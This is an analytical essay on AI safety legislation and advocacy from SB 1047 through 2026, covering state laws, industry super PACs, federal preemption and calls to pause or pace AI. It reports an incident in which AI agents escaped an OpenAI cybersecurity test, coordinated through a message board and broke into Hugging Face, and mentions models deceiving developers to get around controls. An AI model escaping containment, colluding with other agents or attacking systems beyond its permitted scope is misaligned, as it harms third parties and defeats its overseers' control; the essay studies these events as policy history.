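In 2025, before SB 53 became law, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Parts of the version it passed were closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. According to San Francisco Public Press, developers would have to report a model acting without a user's request, theft or "escape" of a model, loss of human control, and unauthorized use. SB 1047's June 2024 draft had nearly the same list and the same 72-hour deadline. New York's maximum fines, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, matched what SB 1047 would have allowed for the cheapest model it covered. New York's legislators probably worked partly from California's vetoed text.

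New York's law later moved closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, it will apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, with a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law keeps the 72-hour deadline. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in both New York and Illinois. In New York, SB 53 can only have inspired the later changes, since the legislature had already voted for the original version.

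Illinois went further than California on audits. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Attempts to require audits in California had failed in 2024 and 2025. The link to SB 1047 is weaker in Illinois than in New York, because Newsom's experts had also recommended independent evaluation, and audits are common in other regulated industries.

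### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and about 700 joined the attack.

The state held a hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happened outside a test meant to provoke it. Mission Local reports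 that SB 53 did not cover several similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. The emergency office replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable.

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The June 2024 draft partly supports him, because it required a report whenever a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company did not make mass casualties more likely, but the case for requiring a report would still have been stronger than under SB 53. In September 2025, legislators limited several kinds of reportable incident under SB 53 to those that cause actual harm, so the compromises that helped the bill pass may also have excluded the break-in.

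Politicians and companies then started to reconsider what they had rejected. On 22 August, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI wanted the state to expand the safeguards in SB 53. The company had opposed that law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Newsom signed state senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which creates a system for independent organizations to assess AI models from January 2027. Participation is voluntary, according to the senator's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

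On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Of two proposals under consideration, one would make companies accept independent assessors who work inside them, and the other would make companies develop a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order does not require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists the four advisers Newsom named five days after the order, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal systems for AI at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The recommendations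 were due on 16 November.

The proposal to put assessors inside companies may go further than SB 1047, which required audits but did not place auditors permanently on site. If California adopts it, the state will have revived one of SB 1047's main ideas in a stronger form.

### What the campaign left behind

After the veto, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said the bill had "inspired a national movement" and that "we're just getting started." Campaigners often say such things after losing, but here we can check several of these claims.

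Calvin stayed in the field. By September 2025 he was general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, another of SB 1047's sponsors, and was answering industry objections to SB 53. A year later he was explaining to reporters what the Hugging Face break-in revealed about the law. Wiener stayed in the state senate and wrote SB 53, and in November 2026 he won Nancy Pelosi's old seat in Congress, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but he will bring his experience with both bills to Washington.

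Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project replaced the third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. More than fifty organizations registered in support, including the state's labor federation, parents' and youth groups, and AI safety organizations. We can't tell how many of them became involved because of SB 1047, but Anthropic wrote in its letter of support that its position came after "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from that bill.

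Legislators reused text as well. Both bills include the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and the plan for CalCompute. They also define AI in nearly the same words, but this is weaker evidence of reuse because the wording closely follows the OECD's definition, which Wiener could have used directly. Both bills focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes that a model commits on its own, and both leave out harm from information that people could find elsewhere.

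The campaigners' new approach answered the earlier objections. SB 1047's rules applied to each large model, while most of SB 53's rules apply to large companies. This made it harder to argue that the bill would hurt startups. It also went against the advice of the governor's experts, who had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because small developers can build risky models. The California Chamber of Commerce quoted that warning to the legislature, without success. Wiener also replaced most of SB 1047's safety requirements with disclosure requirements, dropped liability for harm, and worked with the governor's office before the final vote.

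Wiener's second campaign therefore used people, allies and draft law from the first. As in the Hawaii marriage case, most of these came from running the campaign rather than from losing it. Calvin would probably have stayed in AI policy if Newsom had signed SB 1047, and New York could have copied a successful bill as easily as a vetoed one. The veto itself showed which provisions Newsom would not accept and led him to commission the expert report.

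### Would these laws have come anyway?

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that the law builds on a report he had commissioned (Governor of California, 2025). He had commissioned it in response to Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, and would have had less reason to without that bill. The report did influence SB 53, but it is better understood as a result of the first campaign than as a rival explanation for the law. It also let Newsom sign a law on the same subject without saying that his veto had been wrong.

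Softer opposition better explains why Newsom signed SB 53. When the Assembly committee reviewed the bill in September 2025, it listed five organizations opposed and four that would oppose it unless it was amended. SB 1047 had drawn 165 opponents. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Transformer reported that opponents were still lobbying, though mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. They complained about paperwork and trade secrets instead of warning that the bill would ruin startups.

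In 2025, Wiener and his allies gave up much of what opponents of SB 1047 had objected to, including the liability, shutdown and audit rules, rather than overcoming that opposition. Their experience may have helped them decide what to give up, but any legislator can win over some opponents by weakening a bill.

Some companies were also moving toward disclosure before California required it. Transformer notes that most frontier developers had already signed the European Union's code of practice, which commits them to write safety frameworks, though not to publish them in full. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other companies were already doing. These existing practices make it more likely that some American state would have passed a disclosure law without SB 1047. They also mean that SB 53 changed less than a law usually does.

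Wiener could also have started with a disclosure bill in 2024. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto, so he was not against all regulation. If he would have signed something like SB 53 that year, pursuing SB 1047 first delayed California's law by a year. But no one knows whether he would have, and the industry might have bargained a modest bill down to almost nothing. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate.

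The break-in happened after SB 53 and New York's 2025 vote, so it cannot explain them. It probably does not explain the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July 2026, because the state's legislators usually finish their main session by the end of May. But it is the best explanation for Newsom's order in California. He had not revived the shutdown requirement in the two years since the veto, and he did so within weeks of the August hearing.

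The campaign for SB 1047 may still have affected what he chose. Wiener and his allies had spent a year defending audits and a shutdown requirement, so both were familiar when politicians wanted to respond. But both are also fairly obvious ideas, and people who hear that AI agents have escaped from a test may well ask for an off switch without knowing about the earlier bill. McNerney traces SB 813 to the governor's expert panel, so the idea for that law is older than the break-in.

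### Was the veto a mistake?

By September 2026, Wiener was saying that his critics had been wrong to call the risks science fiction. Calvin said the state could have used SB 1047 to begin setting up mandatory audits and making companies do more to prevent a loss of control. Bores thought Newsom should not have waited for an attack before deciding how to respond to one. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have, very roughly, "sped up state AI policy by about two years."

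Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 and said the state could update it as threats changed. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret signing the letter against SB 1047. Khanna still thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead.

Others think the veto led to a better law. Anthropic told the legislature that SB 53's disclosure rules were an improvement on the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Ziosi and colleagues make the related argument that, because AI changes so fast, governments risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they act too late. They say that making companies disclose what they know gives legislators evidence for better rules later. One co-author, Cuéllar, co-led the governor's report and now works at Anthropic, so they are partly defending their own side's approach. But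 Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047, also thought SB 53 was worth passing, though he told Transformer it would do little about what worries most Americans.

The break-in weakens this argument. SB 53 was meant to produce evidence about dangerous incidents, but it did not require a report on the most serious one so far. The public learned about it from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had allowed in. OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed something irregular in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The law's defenders can answer that it had been in force for only about seven months and that legislators can now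 fix the gap.

SB 1047 might not have prevented the break-in either. A developer can have a way to shut its agents down and fail to use it in time, and auditors who visit once a year can miss what happens between visits. The bill would more probably have given California an earlier report and investigators who could ask what OpenAI knew without needing its permission. The state has since sought some of this through the courts. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

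## What the opponents of AI regulation built after SB 1047

Within a year of the veto, some opponents of SB 1047 had helped start a political network with more than $100 million in pledges, and Republicans in Congress had tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all. If SB 1047 caused this, the campaign for it did its supporters much more harm than the loss of one bill. But the opponents had other reasons to organize, and their money achieved little in the November 2026 elections.

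### The coalition of 2024

The critics who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 ranged from Google to the open-source software maker Mozilla, according to Roll Call (2024). They also included OpenAI, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. The trade group NetChoice and its allies acknowledged in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that Wiener had amended the bill in good faith, but said amendments could not save it because it regulated "model development instead of misuse." That objection applies to almost any safety law for AI developers, so these groups would probably have opposed a milder bill too.

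The eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom opposing the bill were all Democrats. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls their intervention unusual. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had helped write an early federal AI law. After the veto, she said in a statement from the House Science Committee Democrats that the issue "should be handled at the federal level." Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

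The veto renewed calls for Congress to regulate AI, as Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) reported that week. Lofgren wanted federal rules, but companies that mainly wanted to get rid of state rules could also use her argument.

### Lobbyists and super PACs

In the year to August 2025, OpenAI hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with ties to Democrats, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer. They included Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. On 11 August, while legislators were considering SB 53, Lehane asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Supporters of regulation had few people to match this. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites an estimate that the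 equivalent of 15 full-time staff work on AI safety legislation in California.

Two super PACs appeared later that August. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but cannot give it to candidates. Within months, a third network formed to oppose the larger of the two.

| Network | Main backers | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws |
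| Meta California | Meta | Electing state candidates who favor AI |
| Public First | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stronger safeguards |

Particle News reports that Leading the Future planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and that Meta planned to spend tens of millions of dollars in California. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). The network later sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

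Its founders copied Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies used in 2024. Fairshake raised a huge fund, attacked candidates who wanted tighter rules, and supported friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat that year, Fairshake took credit. Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations* cites a Wall Street Journal report that this success emboldened the AI donors.

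Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the money went to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). In 2024 Anthropic had offered SB 1047 only cautious support. Supporters of regulation now had a wealthy ally, though it had commercial interests of its own.

### Overriding state laws

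The push for federal preemption began before the super PACs. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. The idea was less unpopular than the vote suggests, because even Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. But many Republicans wanted to keep their own states' laws on subjects such as child safety and the imitation of musicians' voices.

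Opponents of regulation can also lose forward. Eight weeks after supporters of preemption badly lost that vote, some people who shared their aim responded by starting Leading the Future, an organization for the next contest.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law, because a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Moses writes that California's laws are among the targets and expects the federal government to resist any binding safety standard the state adopts. SB 53 was still in force in the fall of 2026, and New York and Illinois had kept their laws. The threat of a lawsuit may still discourage legislators from writing new ones.

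By 2026 Congress was discussing federal safety rules as well as limits on the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have preempted some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

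Those numbers match SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. In California they determine what companies must plan for and disclose, but in Anthropic's draft they limited when the government could act. A bill's text can therefore help people who want to restrict what its drafters were trying to do. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger rules later.

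Amodei has since said that the draft's preemption was too broad and that he had not read the text himself. He now says Anthropic will support federal rules mainly as a minimum that states can exceed. His full statement appears in Chinese in Song's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026).

### The elections of 2026

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group said it supported AI regulation but Congress should take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI.

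Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge's analysis of campaign filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of what the two networks spent in that year's primaries. Bores finished second in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

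This was a weak victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher, the winner, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost despite outspending its rival by nearly two to one. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI," but a losing candidate has an obvious reason to say that, and most of the money came from his own side. The governor of Illinois was not deterred and signed that state's audit law the following month.

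After the primaries, the AI committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats. Its biggest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where affiliated committees spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

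The two AI networks together spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the November vote. But about $170 million of the $250 million was crypto money, so these losses are stronger evidence about Fairshake than about the AI committees. Fairshake's method also looked less impressive by then, because Sherrod Brown had won his race to return to the Senate even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him.

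Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans in the closest races who had money from either AI network lost, including those Public First had backed. Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Voters were also angry about AI data centers, a separate issue from catastrophic risk, and rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also attributes part of the Democrats' success to opposition to data centers. The campaign for SB 1047 had hardly mentioned data centers, so AI safety advocates can't take much credit for their opponents' losses.

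Scott Wiener won Pelosi's old seat over Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor. Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*), who conceded the day after the vote (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Writing two AI safety bills clearly did not end Wiener's career, but a San Francisco race between two local politicians is poor evidence of what voters elsewhere think about AI.

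Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election. It can draw on that money, and on its donors and consultants, when the next state and federal bills come up.

### How much did SB 1047 cause?

Amodei thinks the campaign for SB 1047 was partly responsible for the opposition that followed. In his statement, he recalls spending hours a day on the bill for several weeks in 2024, including writing much of a letter that proposed amendments. He says the large companies disliked SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and that an investor made extreme threats to get Anthropic to oppose it outright. In his view, safety advocates pushed too strong a bill and made the argument too partisan on social media, which unintentionally strengthened a lasting coalition against regulation that shaped much of AI politics in 2025 and 2026.

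Amodei took part in the negotiations, so his account of what the companies thought deserves some weight. But he is also defending his own decision to seek a weaker bill, and he names nobody who joined the opposition because of how advocates behaved. The dates partly fit his account. OpenAI hired many of its lobbyists in the year after the fight, and Andreessen Horowitz went from opposing SB 1047 to funding Leading the Future.

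But Andreessen Horowitz moved into politics before the bill. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that it would back candidates who supported its view of technology and oppose those who did not. The firm was also a major donor to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, where Josh Vlasto, one of the consultants who run Leading the Future, had worked. This opponent's people, money and methods therefore trace most clearly to crypto.

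The donors said they were responding to the growing number of different state rules (Bloomberg Government, *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million*, 2026). State legislators did introduce more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, most of which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Trump's order creating the task force cited as its example a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which the state's governor had signed in May 2024 while SB 1047 was still in the legislature. The industry also had more money to protect. Investors valued OpenAI at about $86 billion in early 2024 and $300 billion in March 2025.

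SB 53 is a rough test of whether a milder bill would have kept opponents from organizing. Its compromises reduced resistance in Sacramento, yet Leading the Future and Meta California both started while legislators were still debating it. This suggests that advocates could not have avoided the super PACs merely by asking for less, though it doesn't prove that the donors would have organized against any regulation. They may still have been reacting to SB 1047 or to New York's stronger bill.

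Opposition to particular bills also continued after the 2024 and 2025 elections. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic disagreed with other large technology companies over the proposal, even though after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53.

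SB 1047 probably made the opposition organize somewhat sooner and gave its members practice in working together. Most of the money would probably have arrived by the 2026 elections anyway, given Fairshake's example and the number of state bills. The veto is even less likely to have caused the opposition's growth, because if Newsom had signed SB 1047, the companies would have faced binding rules on their models and had a stronger reason to ask Congress to override California. Some of the hostility that followed the campaign was therefore a reaction to the prospect of the bill becoming law, and advocates would have faced it even if they had won.

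## The 2023 call to pause AI training

Eleven months before Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of new technology, asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. No leading company stopped. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of those companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one. The people who made these later calls mostly gave reasons other than the 2023 campaign, so the calls may not be a late victory for it.

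### What the letter asked for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on companies to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If companies did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or ban products already on the market.

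Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first signers, and the institute eventually collected 31,810 signatures. *AI industry pause open letter societal harms*, a column from that spring, reports that some of the people first listed had not signed. It also cites a Forbes report that most of the institute's money came from Musk, who had his own AI ambitions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the letter a "hot mess," partly because she thought such warnings made AI companies seem more powerful than they were.

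The institute could not make anyone pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter. The letter's organizers came away with less than Wiener's allies did after the veto of SB 1047. People who want to pass a bill have to define their terms, negotiate amendments and find out what each opponent will accept, whereas signing a letter only requires agreeing with it. The letter gave the institute signatories, attention and a public position, but no draft law and no coalition with experience of bargaining.

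The signers did call for some policies, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. SB 1047 later had a version of each. But the letter covered them all in one sentence, and the ideas were too common for the resemblance to show that Wiener got them from it. The institute's work with Encode Justice is a better clue. In October 2023 the two groups jointly called for three US policies on AI, and Encode Justice went on to sponsor SB 1047, so at least one of the institute's partners took part in the legislative campaign.

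Another weakness was that the proposed pause did not depend on what a model could do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. It noted that earlier calls for a moratorium had not been linked to such tests. It also cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The institute might have found more support among specialists for a pause that depended on test results, though companies could have agreed to one and then disputed the results.

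### PauseAI and the institute's later campaigns

Two months after the letter, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands. The group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, it organized protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. In June 2025 it held its biggest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and its first training event for volunteers. It now has chapters in about a dozen countries.

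These groups are small. Longterm Wiki's *PauseAI* reports €715,000 in donations to the international group from February 2024 through December 2025. PauseAI US, a separate organization, had revenue of $288,319 in 2024. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes state AI laws, has raised more than a hundred times those two amounts combined.

PauseAI US says it prompted more than a thousand calls from voters to their representatives, about 500 of them against federal preemption of state AI laws. It tracked the calls with a Google form and was trying to raise $10,000 for better software. If those 500 calls were about the moratorium that the Senate overwhelmingly rejected in 2025, they can't have made much difference. But they show that volunteers who joined to demand a pause were willing to work on a more immediate goal.

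The two groups have since split. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes stress that PauseAI US has different leaders and a different approach. PauseAI has also formally withdrawn its endorsement of PauseAI US, objecting to attacks on people's character.

It is unclear how much PauseAI owes to the letter. In its own history, PauseAI says that Meindertsma could no longer ignore the risks of AI, and does not mention the letter. But in a later newsletter, it treated the letter's release as the high point of public awareness so far. The two campaigns also share a demand, and in May 2026 the institute announced a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US (Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026)), equal to more than two-thirds of the group's 2024 revenue. Still, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed many people by the spring of 2023, and somebody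 might have started a similar group without the letter. Vael Gates founded another one, Humans in Control, in January 2026, hoping to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election.

The institute's newsletter also grew, from more than 25,000 subscribers in March 2023 (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) to more than 70,000 now. The letter probably explains only part of this growth, because public interest in AI also rose greatly in those years.

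The institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the letter's clearest successor. The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who also signed the earlier letter. Russell wrote that the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense," but a demand for adequate safety measures. CBS News reported that the organizers also wanted to reach President Trump's supporters, and they signed up the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

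By March 2026, organizations as well as individuals supported the institute. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, religious and parents' groups, and PauseAI. That September, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders were due to appear together at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington (International Business Times UK, *Steve Bannon Joins Bernie Sanders at 'Pro-Human' AI Summit*, 2026). But the institute attracted these allies with a broader message about jobs, dignity and concentrated power; a six-month training pause would probably not have interested most of them.

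### The employees' letter of 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." More than 1,100 people signed within a day, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

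The signers were not asking anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026) that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz thinks the letter's careful wording allowed people to sign even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is or when to act (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). He quotes an estimate that the signers made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, had joined OpenAI by then and signed too. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

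The employees' letter has a few links to the 2023 campaign. Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, supported the letter, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. Encode had been the institute's partner in October 2023, but it had also worked on SB 1047 and SB 53 since then, so it could have joined this campaign without the 2023 one.

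The wording has a closer source. In June 2026 Anthropic published research on AI systems that help build their successors, and the company says this work pointed to the need for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. The employees used the same phrase a month later. The idea of a coordinated slowdown also predates the 2023 letter, whose signers quoted an OpenAI statement that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased computing power, and added, "That point is now." In July 2026 OpenAI was still saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

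OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week before the employees published their letter. The organizers had probably started before the disclosure, because a week is a short time to organize people at rival companies and the letter does not mention the break-in. But the news very likely helped them collect signatures. Representative Josh Gottheimer cited the recent break-ins when he endorsed the letter (Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*).

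Sam Altman said the break-in had also forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI therefore stopped some training three years after the institute asked, but only after its own agents had attacked another company.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. Earlier in 2026 he had still thought even a substantial slowdown was unworkable, so events that year seem to have changed his mind.

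Amodei linked to the 2023 letter and said a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to a significant degree. In his view, studying them to learn about later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That objection is reasonable for a 2023 pause meant for technical research, but less convincing for one meant for regulation, which takes years to set up. The 2023 signers wanted companies to use the pause to work with governments on regulators, audits and ways to track large computing clusters. In 2026 Amodei signed a statement saying that the world still lacked the "technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI. Companies and governments could have started on some of these tools in 2023, though they might have wasted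 a six-month pause.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favorably. Musk thus supported both the 2023 letter and the 2026 proposal, though he had built his own AI company in between. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

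In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a US law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI. For example, they might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian countries might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely.

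People who want a pause do not see this as their victory. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

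### Did the early call cost credibility?

One criticism of the 2023 letter is that its signers raised the alarm too early and made later warnings easier to dismiss. Amodei has made a broader complaint, without singling out the letter. He thinks some of the loudest people in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and that this made a backlash inevitable.

The employees' choice of words in 2026 gives this criticism some support. According to Mowshowitz, they deliberately used the word "pacing" to distinguish their request from earlier calls for a pause or shutdown. One signer at OpenAI said their letter was the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable." But people who work at AI companies have obvious reasons to dislike a pause, and might have avoided the word anyway. The false signatures embarrassed the institute in 2023 but did not stop it from attracting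 many more signers in 2025.

Pause advocates reply that a bold demand makes milder ones easier to accept. PauseAI US says most of its benefit will probably come from "moving the Overton window," the range of policies people consider acceptable, even if nobody ever signs the treaty it wants. The events of 2026 are consistent with this. The employees could present themselves as moderates because others were demanding a pause, and they won over at least one opponent of SB 1047. But they might have seemed just as moderate after the break-in if nobody had proposed a pause.

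There is little evidence for either argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, which would be surprising if the 2023 call had badly damaged the cause. But if the call had helped build support, some of the new supporters would probably have said so, and Amodei said nearly the opposite. It would help to survey the July signers about whether the 2023 letter made them more or less willing to sign, but nobody seems to have done this.

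## What the cases share, where they differ, and what broader studies add

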